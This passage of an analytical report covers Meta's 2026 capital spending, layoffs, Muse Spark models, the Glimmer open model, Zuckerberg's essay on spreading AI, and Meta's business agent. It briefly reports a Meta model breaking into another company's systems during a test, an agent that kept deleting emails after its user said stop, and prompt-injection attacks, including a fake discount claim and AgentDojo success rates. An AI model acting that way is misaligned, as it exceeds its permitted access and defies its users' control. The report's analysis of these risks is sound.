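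To reach the new range, Meta would have to spend an average of $35–42 billion in each of the three remaining quarters, about twice as much as in the first. Free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion by the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

Zuckerberg said that most of the $10 billion increase came from higher prices for components, particularly memory. A smaller part came from extra data center costs to provide capacity for future years. So most of the extra money would cover higher prices for roughly the machines Meta had already planned to buy, rather than add computing.

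Meta left its forecast for total 2026 expenses unchanged at $162–169 billion. That is consistent with higher server prices, because only part of the price of a server bought in 2026 counts as an expense that year.

### Contracts for later years

Li also told investors that Meta's contractual commitments had risen by $107 billion in a single quarter. These are binding promises to pay for goods and services not yet delivered. The increase came from multi-year deals to rent computing from cloud companies and agreements to buy infrastructure.

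These commitments don't count as capital expenditure when Meta signs them. If Meta ordered $10 billion of servers in March 2026 for delivery and payment in 2027, its commitments would rise by $10 billion at once, but the purchase would count as capital expenditure only in 2027. If it instead rented $10 billion of cloud capacity over five years, its commitments would rise by the same amount, but an ordinary rental like this never counts as capital expenditure, because Meta doesn't own the machines. It would pay about $2 billion a year as a running cost. The capital expenditure forecast therefore leaves out a growing part of what Meta spends on computing.

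Meta's non-cancelable contracts totaled $237.67 billion at the end of March, according to *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly filing. About $42 billion was due in the rest of 2026 and $48 billion in 2027, which leaves nearly $148 billion for later years. Meta listed another $183 billion for leases that had not yet started, mostly on data centers, with terms of up to 30 years. In April it signed further contracts worth about $24 billion.

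Some terms show how much suppliers could ask for. One purchase agreement required Meta to set aside $5 billion in cash. Meta also promised to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years if the provider could not sell it to other customers.

These contracts weaken one of Meta's main reassurances, that it could slow down if it turned out to need less computing. Zuckerberg made this argument in October 2025, and Li repeated it on the call. Meta could hold off on data centers it has not yet started, but it would still owe the $238 billion and would have to find a use for the capacity or someone to take it over.

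### Why agents need so much computing

Li ranked inference for agents above training among the purposes of the investments. Agents need a lot of inference because the model runs again at every step, each time on a longer text.

Suppose a chat question and its conversation come to 1,000 tokens, which the model reads once before it answers. An agent might start with 3,000 tokens, because it also needs instructions and a list of tools, and each step might add 2,000 tokens of web pages, emails and plans. Over *n* steps, the model reads:

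3,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens

A 20-step job requires reading 440,000 tokens, 440 times as many as the chat reply. A 40-step job requires reading 1.68 million, so doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the reading.

Developers avoid much of this by storing the model's intermediate results, so it processes only the new text at each step. In the 20-step job, that cuts the total to 41,000 tokens, still 41 times the chat reply. The stored results take up memory on the chips for as long as the job runs, so expensive memory is a particular problem for a company that wants to run agents.

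An agent also works when nobody is typing. If a billion people had agents that ran automatically every half hour, as OpenClaw does by default, Meta would have to start about 556,000 runs per second, in addition to any that users requested. Meta could save money by running them less often, using a smaller model for routine checks, or postponing less urgent jobs until its machines are less busy.

Meta did not say how much of the $125–145 billion was for agents. It uses the same data centers to train models and to choose which posts and ads to show, and Li said that employees' use of agents was adding to demand. Investors therefore couldn't work out what the agent plan would cost.

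When Bernstein analyst Mark Shmulik asked about spending in 2027, Li gave no figure and described the planning as "very dynamic". She said Meta had repeatedly underestimated its computing needs because AI had advanced and its teams kept finding good new projects. Her explanation is a reason to expect higher spending, but it doesn't show that the spending is profitable, because teams inside a company will usually find uses for more computing, especially if they don't have to pay for it.

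### Meta's own chips

Zuckerberg said Meta was trying to get more for its money. It was installing more than one gigawatt of chips that it was developing with Broadcom, "significant amounts" of chips from AMD, and new systems from Nvidia. A gigawatt measures the electricity the chips draw and is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

A company that runs the same few kinds of program on a vast scale can save money by using chips designed for those programs, and it can bargain better by buying from several suppliers. Zuckerberg didn't say how much Meta expected to save or which chips would run agents.

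He argued that agents improve when one company optimizes everything from the data center to the model to the product, and that Meta therefore had to build all three. OpenClaw is a partial counterexample, since it became popular while running on other companies' models. Building all three probably matters more for cost, because a company that serves billions of free users can't easily pay another company's profit margin every time an agent runs.

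### The question about returns

Brian Nowak asked what would show, over the next 12 to 24 months, that Meta was on the way to a healthy return on invested capital, meaning its yearly profit compared with the money it had put in. Zuckerberg began by calling this "a very technical question", and his answer included his three milestones but no target return, revenue figure or deadline. He said he was "quite comfortable" that the lab was on track to be a leading one. He also said Li could add something on the financial specifics, but the call went straight to the next analyst.

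Meta would have to earn roughly $30 billion a year, on top of electricity and staff costs, to justify spending $135 billion, the middle of its forecast. This rough estimate assumes that the money buys assets lasting eight years on average, which would take about $17 billion a year to replace, and that investors want a 10% annual return, or $13.5 billion. Quarterly ad revenue was $13.6 billion higher than in the first quarter of 2025, a pace of $54 billion a year, so ads could plausibly pay for one year's construction if the new computing caused enough of that growth. Agents could not do so yet, since all the apps' revenue from sources other than ads was running at about $3.5 billion a year. Meta also planned to spend on a similar scale again.

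### The fall in the share price

Meta's shares fell more than 6% in after-hours trading on 29 April (Gerut, 2026, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*). They closed nearly 9% lower the next day (Fortune, 2026), which Bloomberg's *Meta Shares Plunge on Rising Concern About AI Spending Spree* (2026) called the biggest fall in six months.

Most reports blamed the spending forecast for the fall in Meta's shares. According to *Meta stock slumps after JPM downgrade, rising capex outweighs solid results* (2026), analysts had expected about $125.3 billion for the year, which was close to the bottom of the new range. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told Gerut that the fall was a clear reaction to the forecast and that investors were "getting a little frustrated at the amount of cash they're burning".

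JPMorgan's earlier downgrade of the shares was another possible cause, and Fortune also pointed to a drop of 20 million in daily users. But that drop was only about 0.6%, and Meta attributed it to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia.

Alphabet and Amazon were also spending heavily on AI, but their shares rose after they reported results the same evening. Both have cloud businesses that rent computing to other companies, and both reported AI-driven growth in those businesses. Kwok (2026) noted for Reuters Breakingviews that Meta had no such business to offset its costs. Investors seem to have objected more to the lack of customers already paying for Meta's investment than to its size.

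### The job cuts of May 2026

Meta was also cutting jobs to help pay for its computing. Zuckerberg had said on the January results call that one very talented person could now complete projects that used to need big teams (Axios, *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce*, 2026). He and his executives were drawing up Project OT that month. Klaric (2026) wrote in *The Pulse* that Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60%. Stan (2026) wrote more cautiously, in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, that Meta had explored cutting some teams by up to 60%.

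News of the cuts leaked well before Meta announced them. Reuters reported in March that Meta was preparing "sweeping" layoffs. On 19 April, The Next Web reported in *Meta targets 20 May for 8,000 layoffs* (2026) that Meta planned to lay off 8,000 people on 20 May and that more cuts would follow in the second half of the year.

In a memo to staff on 23 April, Janelle Gale, Meta's head of human resources, wrote that the company would lay off 10% of employees, about 8,000 people, on 20 May. Meta would also leave 6,000 open jobs unfilled, according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026). Gale said the cuts would make Meta more efficient and the savings would help pay for its other investments.

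Li repeated both reasons on the call. Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked how much of the reduction came from AI doing the work and how much from a need to stay efficient. Li didn't give a breakdown, and said Meta did not know what its best size would be in the future.

The savings could cover only a small part of the investment. Even if each of the 8,000 employees cost Meta $500,000 a year, including shares, it would save $4 billion a year. Leaving the 6,000 jobs unfilled would save another $3 billion at the same rate. The $7 billion total is less than the $10 billion Meta had just added to its capital forecast, mainly because of component prices.

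Two days before the layoffs, Gale announced that Meta was moving 7,000 people to AI work, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Meta had already begun moving people into Maher Saba's applied engineering group, which had about 2,000 employees and roughly 50 per manager. Employees could not refuse the move, which some called the "Draft", but Meta said those who joined would be safe from the layoffs. The group was to build AI tools using data from the program that recorded what employees did on their computers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026). More than 1,000 employees signed a petition against that program.

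The layoffs began in Singapore, where emails went out at 4 a.m. on 20 May. Meta had told staff to work from home that day. In a memo, Zuckerberg wrote that "success isn't a given" in AI and that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce*). The same article puts Meta's job cuts since 2022 at more than 30,000. In June, Zuckerberg repeated his assurance about layoffs and admitted to mistakes in the overhaul (IANS, 2026, *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*).

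The assurance mattered because executives had planned a second round of cuts for November, which Zuckerberg later dropped. Globes (2026), an Israeli business newspaper, reported that Meta's internal data showed more technical faults and longer times to deal with them, and that employees' satisfaction had plunged. The report helps to separate two motives that Li had not distinguished. Meta could justify the May cuts by the need to save money, whether or not agents could do the work, but the November cuts seem to have depended much more on the agents.

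Meta's headcount fell by more than the layoffs alone would explain:

| Date | Employees |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 |
| 30 June 2026 | 75,472 |
| 30 September 2026 | 66,775 |

Meta said its June headcount still included about 8,000 people it had laid off. It recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs, or nearly $150,000 per person. Most of them were due to leave the count by the end of September. Veiga reported that headcount was then 15% lower than a year earlier. The company shrank by about 11,200 people between March and September, so at least 3,200 of that reduction must have come from other departures that Meta did not replace.

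## From the April plan to a working personal agent, May to early September 2026

Six days after the April call, two news reports described the personal agent for which Zuckerberg had refused to give a release date. The Financial Times reported on 5 May that Meta was building a highly personalized assistant for everyday tasks, to run on Muse Spark. One source said a group of staff was already trying it, and another said Meta wanted a product similar to OpenClaw, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Plans Advanced ‘Agentic’ AI Assistant for Consumers* (2026). The same day, The Information's *Meta Is Building an AI Agent Called ‘Hatch’* (2026) reported that the agent's internal name was Hatch.

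### Hatch

Meta had started work on the agent well before Zuckerberg told investors about it in April. He said in October that the Muse agent had taken about eight months to go from whiteboard to product. If he was counting to the release on 8 September, work began around early January, shortly after Meta announced the purchase of Manus and three months before it released Muse Spark. If he meant the version that staff were testing in May, work began earlier still.

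In May, Engadget's *Meta's AI agent plans reportedly include an OpenClaw competitor* reported that Meta was testing the agent on models from Anthropic, a competitor, and planned to move it to Muse Spark later. The team's January start helps explain this choice, since it had no finished Muse model to use then.

Meta trained Hatch on simulated copies of real websites, including DoorDash, Etsy, Reddit, Yelp and Outlook. In the DoorDash copy, an agent can repeat the same order a thousand times without placing a real one, and a program can check each order against the request. But Meta can't learn from a copy how the real company will treat an agent. For example, Axios reported that the restaurant booking service Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

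Most of what the sources said about Hatch was correct. The Information had reported that the name might change, and it did. Engadget expected a launch closer to the end of the year, but it came earlier. On 24 August The Information reported from internal documents that Hatch could launch within several weeks, and Meta released the Muse agent 15 days later.

The Information wrote that Meta's goal was "internal testing by the end of June". Babu, reporting for Reuters, took this to mean finishing the tests by then, which fits better with the Financial Times' report that staff were already testing the assistant in May.

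The shopping tool was a separate project from Hatch, although Engadget's account treats the two as one. A user would tap an item in an Instagram video or post to learn more about it, go to the seller's page and pay without leaving Instagram, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta builds AI agent called Hatch and a separate AI shopping tool* (2026). Meta wanted to launch the tool before October to compete with TikTok Shop. The release of the Muse agent confirmed the reports about Hatch but not those about the shopping tool.

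### Muse Spark 1.1 and the price of a task

Meta updated the underlying model three times over the summer. It released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July and for the first time let developers pay to use one of its models, through a public preview of its API in the United States.

Several of the changes were for long tasks. The context window grew to about a million tokens, four times its size in April. In *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), Meta said that the model keeps the steps it will need later when it compacts its context. This was an important improvement because Summer Yue had blamed compaction for her deleted emails.

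Meta also trained the model to work as a sub-agent that hands back any decision that would exceed its permissions. The model also learned to choose between clicking and writing a short script when using a computer. For example, renaming 200 photos is much faster with a script than by clicking.

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' index, up from 43 for the April model on the same scale. It did especially well at using software tools. On MCP Atlas, a test of tasks that need several tool calls, it passed 88.1%, compared with 83.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Meta Sparks A Price War*. It was still behind the leading models in general ability. Weiss (2026) noted in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that Meta had not compared it with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

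Muse Spark 1.1's price was more unusual than its scores. Meta charged $1.25 per million tokens for new input, $0.15 for input it had already processed and stored, and $4.25 for output. The same amount of output cost $25 from Claude Opus 4.8, $30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $50 from Fable 5. Zuckerberg called other labs' prices "very extreme". But a lower price per token doesn't always make a task cheaper, because some models use more tokens than others. Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.26 for Muse Spark 1.1 and $0.21 for OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, which had the same score.

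These prices allow a rough estimate of what an agent's work costs. In the earlier example of a 20-step job, the model processes 41,000 new tokens and rereads 399,000 stored ones. If it also writes 10,000 tokens, the job costs:

41,000 × $1.25/million + 399,000 × $0.15/million + 10,000 × $4.25/million ≈ $0.15

Fifteen cents is cheap for booking a hotel, but if a billion people each ran one such job a day, it would cost about $56 billion a year at these prices. Meta's own costs are presumably lower than what it charges developers, but a company that wants to give agents away still has good reason to work hard on making them cheap to run.

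### Versions 1.2 and 1.3

On 5 August, Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code, a terminal agent for programmers. Meta trained the two together. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, saw the release as more evidence that long sequences of tool calls had become the most important thing a model does.

Meta presented 1.2 as a coding update. Its score on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 76.2% to 82.9%, according to van Weelie (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. However, Meta had tested the new model inside Muse Code and the old one inside a different program, so some of the gain may have come from the program. eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.2*, a software vendor's article, points this out and cites results from Artificial Analysis that look quite different. Terminal-Bench rose by only 2.2 points, while the rating for general knowledge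 work rose by 254. That rating uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 254-point lead means winning about 81% of comparisons:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−254/400)) ≈ 0.81

For the personal agent, then, 1.2 was probably a bigger step than Meta's description suggested.

Meta kept the standard price and added a discount of more than 90% for developers who let it use their data to improve its products. They paid $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens. At those rates, with stored input at $0.002, the hotel booking costs less than a cent. Wang later said that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen this option. The size of the discount gives some idea of how much Meta values records of real work.

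Muse Spark 1.3 came out on 2 September, six days before the Muse agent. Wang told Axios that its usability improvements would help with personal agents that work around the clock (*Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues*, Axios). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), the model asks questions when a request is ambiguous, asks for help when stuck, and seeks confirmation before actions with serious consequences. It is also better at telling which task a new message refers to, including when the user interrupts. Yue's agent had failed at this when it kept deleting emails after she told it to stop.

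Meta published these scores for 1.3 and its competitors:

| Test | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0), task completed | 17.9% | 32.0% | 27.3% | 31.4% |
| The same test, with partial credit | 47.6% | 66.9% | 62.7% | 68.3% |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 38.2 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| Following instructions in agent tasks (Meta's own test) | 46.2 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
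| Recall from very long texts (MRCR, 512,000 to 1 million tokens) | 55.5 | 98.1 | 73.8 | not given |
| Long programming tasks (DeepSWE v1.1) | 55.0 | 75.4 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Knowledge work (GDPval-AA v2, Elo) | 1,615 | 1,754 | 1,710 | 1,824 |

Meta had nearly caught up with the other two companies' models. The first two rows are the most discouraging for anyone planning to use an agent, because all the models got far into many tasks that they did not finish. For example, an agent that finds a hotel and fills in the form but enters the wrong month gets partial credit in a test, even though it hasn't booked a room for the dates its user needs.

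Meta's comparison overstates the improvement over 1.2. Meta ran 1.3 in its "max" mode, which reasons longest, but ran 1.2 in the next mode down. It also gave 1.2 a DeepSWE score of 55.0%, lower than the 59.3% it had reported in August. Max mode was not available at launch because Meta wanted to do more safety tests first, though this made little difference to general ability: Artificial Analysis scored the available mode at 61, one point below max. *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that 1.3 wrote 120 million tokens to complete all of Artificial Analysis's tests, against a median of 72 million for comparable models. The low price per token therefore overstates the saving.

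By then, one of Meta's own models had broken into another company's systems during a test, after a contractor gave it access to the internet. Wang said Meta had increased its spending on safety but, unlike other leading labs, had not needed to pause any work.

### Muse Glimmer, an agent model for one graphics card

Muse Spark stayed closed, but on 10 August, between its last two updates, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model that anyone can download, change and use commercially. Raschka observed in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* that it was Meta's first open-weight language model since Llama.

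Meta made Glimmer by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The large model might give "book" 60%, "reserve" 30% and everything else 10%. A common form of distillation trains the small model to match all these probabilities, so it learns that "reserve" is also plausible. It therefore learns more from each example than it would in ordinary training, which would teach it only that the next token was "book".

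Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters, of which 28 billion handle text. At the usual 16 bits each, the text part would need about 56 GB of memory, more than a consumer graphics card has. Meta therefore stored these parameters less precisely, at a little under five bits each on average, which cut the file to 16.8 GB. Meta's model page, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, reports that this reduced accuracy by 1% across 15 benchmarks. With the part that reads images and some working memory, the model fits on a 24 GB card.

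Speed was the other obstacle, because a model normally writes one token at a time. Meta added a much smaller "drafter" model that guesses up to 16 tokens at once. Glimmer checks the whole block in a single pass, keeps the correct tokens and fixes the first wrong one. The drafter doesn't change the output, but it raised the speed from 75 to 233 tokens per second on an Nvidia RTX 5090 card, and only from 24 to 38 on an Apple M4 Max.

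Meta explained the purpose of the model by pointing out that an agent that manages a schedule, drafts replies and organizes files "needs deep access to your context". If the model runs in a data center, all of that goes to the company that runs it. A local model can read a tax return or a medical letter without sending it anywhere. Glimmer also works with OpenClaw, so people can combine a free agent with a free model and keep both on their own machine. (In the example in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), OpenClaw connects to a copy of Glimmer on a rented server, which gives up much of this advantage.)

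Running the model at home stops the AI company from seeing the data, but everyone else who could see it still can. Gmail messages are still on Google's computers, and web searches still go to a search engine. Running the model at home also doesn't stop prompt injection. In a version of the AgentDojo test, 28.4% of attacks on Glimmer succeeded, compared with 25.6% for Google's similar-sized Gemma 4 and 40.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The Irish Times warned that someone who hijacks a local agent could reach documents that have never been online. Meta recommended adding protections around the model, but home users must set these up themselves.

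Glimmer is also much less capable than Spark, scoring 953 on the knowledge work test in the table above, roughly 800 points below Muse Spark 1.3. It needs more memory than most laptops have, including the one The Irish Times' columnist was writing on. For now, a local agent is an option for enthusiasts, and most people who want a capable agent will have to let a company run it.

### The forecast of July 2026

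On the second-quarter call of 29 July, Zuckerberg predicted that billions of people would have a personal agent within five years, to help with their finances, health, relationships and homes. In April, he had given no date for reaching that many people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*, called the prediction the boldest version yet of a pitch Zuckerberg had been making for months, and noted that Meta's free cash flow had just fallen by 91%.

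The forecast is more plausible than it may sound. Meta had more than 10 million Muse accounts by 21 October. To reach two billion by the end of July 2031, that number would have to double about every seven and a half months. Meta can promote the agent in apps that 3.6 billion people use every day. Other companies' agents would also count, since Zuckerberg did not say that everyone would use Meta's.

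Meta could reach two billion accounts by putting a button in WhatsApp, but most of their owners might use it only to ask questions, not to have an agent handle their finances. The forecast would be more informative if Zuckerberg had said how many people would let an agent act for them each week. Earlier the same month, he had told employees that agents were improving more slowly than he had hoped.

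### The August essay

Zuckerberg explained the reasoning behind this plan in *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day as Muse Glimmer. He had already outlined the argument in a Wall Street Journal article on 28 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026).

In the essay, published by Meta, he argues that because people disagree about what is good, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values above others'. He therefore thinks it could never be benevolent to everyone, however carefully its makers trained it. He would rather rely on a balance of power, in which many people and institutions have capable AI and keep each other in check.

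His clearest example is a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today, when the richer side can often afford better lawyers. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix the weaknesses first.

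Under Zuckerberg's plan, Meta would offer free agents to billions of people and sell extra computing to those who want more. He also promised a private mode for agents. Axios pointed out that this would be a big change, since Meta AI's policies let the company train on nearly every conversation, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Meta would release some open models, which nobody can take away from people who have downloaded them. Zuckerberg also wanted labs to give the government early versions of new models so that it could repair important systems before the public release.

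He also proposed limiting his own power by having Meta's board approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, but he controls Meta, as the essay acknowledges, so he has a lot of influence over who sits on the board.

Critics mostly doubted his motives. 404 Media described the essay as a defence against the backlash to AI and to Meta's own practices. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, Daly, who uses AI every day and advises companies on it, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land noted that the essay describes agents that serve only their users but never mentions advertising, a striking omission because Meta depends on it. These doubts do not make the argument wrong, but Anthony Aguirre went further and objected that nobody could control such AI. Fortune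 (2026) reported that he wanted companies to build "controllable AI tools" instead.

### Does wide distribution make AI safer?

Zuckerberg's warning about concentration is well founded. A lab that keeps its strongest model to itself has an advantage that no outsider can check, and good intentions are poor protection against that. His argument about hacking is also plausible, because when one person finds a flaw, the repair can protect everyone. But this works only if people install repairs before attackers can exploit the flaw, which is difficult for hospitals and factories with old equipment.

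Biological weapons are a much harder case for him. A lawsuit has two sides and a judge, and better lawyers on both sides can cancel out. An epidemic needs only one attacker to succeed. Suppose a billion people have a capable agent, one in a million of them wants to cause an epidemic, and each of those thousand has a 0.1% chance of managing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

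The numbers are invented, but they show that it doesn't help much if nearly everyone is well-meaning. Lowering each attempt's chance of working helps more. If better defences cut that chance from 0.1% to 0.01%, the total falls to about 10%. Zuckerberg's own proposals include such defences, namely tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, and neither depends on giving everyone a powerful model. He also says Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear, but the first example could be a catastrophic pandemic.

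Meta's conduct is more cautious than the essay. Before adding protections, Meta had rated Muse Spark "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, and its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) again found that the unprotected model reached that threshold. The company released the weaker Glimmer instead of the model that worried its own testers. That seems sensible, but it also means that one company decided which capabilities the public may have.

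Giving everyone access to AI doesn't give everyone equal power. Zuckerberg expects the police and the army to stay ahead of criminals partly because they will have more computing, and so get more intelligence "from the same models". By the same logic, a bank that buys 10,000 times as much computing as a customer will have a far better AI lawyer than the customer's free agent. The balance he wants would also require spreading computing widely, but most of it would be in a few companies' data centers.

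Zuckerberg's argument is weakest on alignment. He argues that people won't use agents they don't trust, so if billions of people use and scrutinize them, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". But people can trust a product mistakenly. Yue, whose job is alignment, trusted her agent for weeks because it had worked well on a small inbox. Users can notice a wrong booking, but they are unlikely to notice that an agent slightly favors sellers who pay a commission, or that it would behave differently in a situation that has not come up yet. Billions of users would be good evidence that agents are useful, but someone would still have to test whether they are safe in cases that ordinary use rarely reveals.

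## Business agents, from small tests to general release

Meta released its business agent three months before its personal one. On 3 June 2026, at a conference in London, it opened Meta Business Agent to businesses of all sizes worldwide, according to Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026). The agent, which Meta called Business AI during testing, answers customers in Meta's messaging apps.

### One conversation on WhatsApp

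A shop first has to give the agent information to use in its answers. Meta's guide to the Business Agent Platform, the version for larger companies, lists business information, frequently asked questions, websites and files as sources. The agent can also recommend products from the shop's catalog. Sets of instructions called skills determine its tone and priorities. If the shop connects its own software, the agent can look up an order or book an appointment. The software can also notify the agent of events such as a completed payment.

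Meta's pricing guide for developers includes an example conversation. A shopper has left an item in her online basket without paying, and the shop sends her a reminder on WhatsApp. She asks whether the item comes in a small, then asks about white, and the agent answers both questions. She then says she is ready to pay but her card has expired. The agent hands the conversation to a member of staff, who replies, and the shop sends an order confirmation. The exchange takes less than an hour.

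The guide doesn't explain how the agent finds its answers. To answer the question about size, the agent would presumably use the reminder to identify which item she means, then look it up. A catalog can show that the shop sells the item in small, but only the stock system shows whether any are left. If a shop doesn't connect its stock system, its agent might sell items that are out of stock.

The shop decides when a person takes over. Meta lists closing sales among the agent's abilities, but in this example a person deals with an expired card. Meta wrote the example to explain its charges, so it isn't evidence that the agent couldn't have finished the sale. Bringing in a person at that point is sensible, because a mistake could cost the customer money.

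The agent can reply to customers but can't start a conversation. Each customer message opens or restarts a 24-hour window for replies. After that, the shop can write only with a template message, which Meta prices separately. So if a customer doesn't write for two days, the agent can't ask whether they still want the item.

A business agent also reads messages from strangers, whereas a personal agent gets its instructions mainly from its owner. A customer could falsely claim that the manager has approved a 90% discount, which is a crude form of prompt injection. The shop's best protection is to have its checkout system set the price, so that the agent can't give the discount whatever the customer writes.

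Meta does not offer the platform version to businesses in finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs or matrimony services. The guide doesn't explain the exclusions, but many of these fields have strict rules, and a wrong answer about a loan or a medicine can do much more harm than one about clothing.

### The rollout

Meta began a free test of the agent in India, Mexico and Brazil in October 2024, according to Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger*. In the first quarter of 2026, it extended the WhatsApp version to small and medium-sized businesses across Latin America and Indonesia, and the Messenger version to Asia-Pacific.

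In April, Li had promised investors that the agent would expand to more countries, and the June release went further. Meta (2026) announced that it was offering the agent globally and adding it to Instagram. A small business could set it up within minutes. Larger companies could use the platform to connect the agent to hundreds of other systems, including Shopify, which runs online shops, and Zendesk, which manages customer support. The agent became available on the WhatsApp version of the platform on 1 July, but only to businesses that were in countries Meta had authorized and that passed its verification checks.

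The June version mostly served customers who had already contacted a business, although Zuckerberg had said in April that the agent would also help businesses find new customers. Meta added a morning briefing that tells owners about chats they missed overnight, but only for selected businesses, and others had to join a waiting list. It promised to add market research, information about competitors and help with the owner's calendar later.

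### What the figures count

Meta says the agent handled about 1 million conversations a week at the start of 2026 and more than 10 million a week by late April. It also says more than 1 million businesses were using the agent by 3 June.

Dividing the number of weekly conversations by the number of businesses gives about ten conversations per business each week. This figure is rough because the two counts are five weeks apart and both are minimums, but it suggests that most of these businesses were small or used the agent lightly. The agent also handled a tiny share of all messaging between businesses and customers. Ten million conversations a week is about 1.4 million a day, or roughly one for every 700 of the billion business threads active on Meta's apps each day, if a conversation and a thread are comparable.

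The tenfold growth also overstates how much more popular the agent became with businesses that already had it, because Meta was opening it to new countries at the same time.

Neither figure measures sales or satisfaction. A conversation counts whether the customer buys something, gives up or asks for a human. A business may stay in the count even if its owner is unhappy with the agent. The agent was also free at the time, so trying it cost little.

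Meta could measure the business agent's results by assigning some customers at random to the agent and others to staff, then comparing how many bought something and how many complained. It already tests its advertising tools for their effect on sales. On the April call, Li said that advertisers who used its video generator had conversion rates more than 3% higher in tests, but she gave no such result for the business agent.

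### What a reply costs

The free period on the WhatsApp platform ended on 1 August 2026, when Meta began charging $2 per million tokens. A typical reply uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, so it costs 4 to 5 cents, including delivery.

Meta's example of a simple inquiry is a customer asking when a shop opens. It takes four replies and about 80,000 tokens, and costs 16 cents. A sentence giving the opening hours is only about 20 tokens long, so nearly all of the charge must be for text the agent reads, such as the shop's instructions and files. In a harder example, helping a customer assemble a product takes ten replies and about 250,000 tokens, and costs 50 cents.

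Meta tells businesses that they pay "proportionally to the value delivered". This overstates the link between price and value, because Meta charges by the token, and tokens measure computing. An agent that misunderstands a customer and needs ten replies costs more than one that answers correctly in two. Token pricing also differs from the payment for results that Zuckerberg had predicted in July.

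Whether the agent is worth its price depends on how many conversations lead to a sale. Suppose each takes two replies, as in the shopping example, and one in 20 ends in a purchase. The shop then pays $1.60 to $2.00 per sale:

20 × 2 × $0.04 = $1.60, and 20 × 2 × $0.05 = $2.00

A clothes shop could easily afford this, but a café selling $4 coffees could not.

On 1 October Meta also began charging for ordinary replies, which had been free since November 2024. These include messages that staff type themselves and messages from another company's AI. The price is fixed for each country. Meta estimates that 1,000 AI replies to customers in Brazil would cost:

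| Who supplies the AI | Cost of 1,000 replies |
|---|---|
| Another company, simpler model | about $27 |
| Meta Business Agent | $40–50 |
| Another company, more complex model | about $97 |

Meta's agent is therefore not the cheapest option even in Meta's own comparison, though it may give better answers than the simpler model. Meta's delivery charge makes up only $6.80 of the other two totals, so in Brazil the charge gives businesses little reason to choose Meta's agent. But Meta can change the charge every quarter, which gives it some control over what its competitors' customers pay.

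When Meta began charging for the agent, businesses could pay only through a credit line with Meta, for which many smaller companies may not have qualified. Meta would not deliver the agent's messages for a business with no payment method. For more than five weeks, until Meta began accepting cards on 8 September, a business without a credit line could therefore use the agent only in tests.

Small businesses that use the ordinary WhatsApp Business app are on a different plan. Omnichat, which sells messaging software, reported that some tiers of WhatsApp Business Premium, a monthly subscription, would include the agent. As of August, Meta had not published what each tier would contain.

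### Other Meta AI products for businesses

Meta has several AI products for businesses with similar names. The Meta AI business assistant deals with advertisers on Meta's behalf, while the business agent talks to a company's own customers. Meta began testing the assistant in late 2025 and had released it to all eligible advertisers by April. Li said it had helped raise the resolution rate for common account problems by 20%. Meta has not given a comparable figure for the business agent.

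The ads connectors work with agents from other companies. Advertisers could already manage campaigns with outside software through Meta's Marketing API. With a connector, an advertiser can ask the agent it already uses to find and change ads that are doing badly, which saves it from learning another tool. But an agent that can change a campaign could waste its budget, so the advertiser would be wise to set a spending limit that the agent cannot raise.

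The newest of these products is the Meta Enterprise Platform, which Meta (2026) announced on 28 September. Meta will use it to sell Muse and its other AI tools to businesses. Meta hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai, the chief executive of the database company MongoDB, to run the platform as chief enterprise platform officer. MongoDB's shares fell as much as 27%, according to *"Next major pillar": Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (Dina, 2026).

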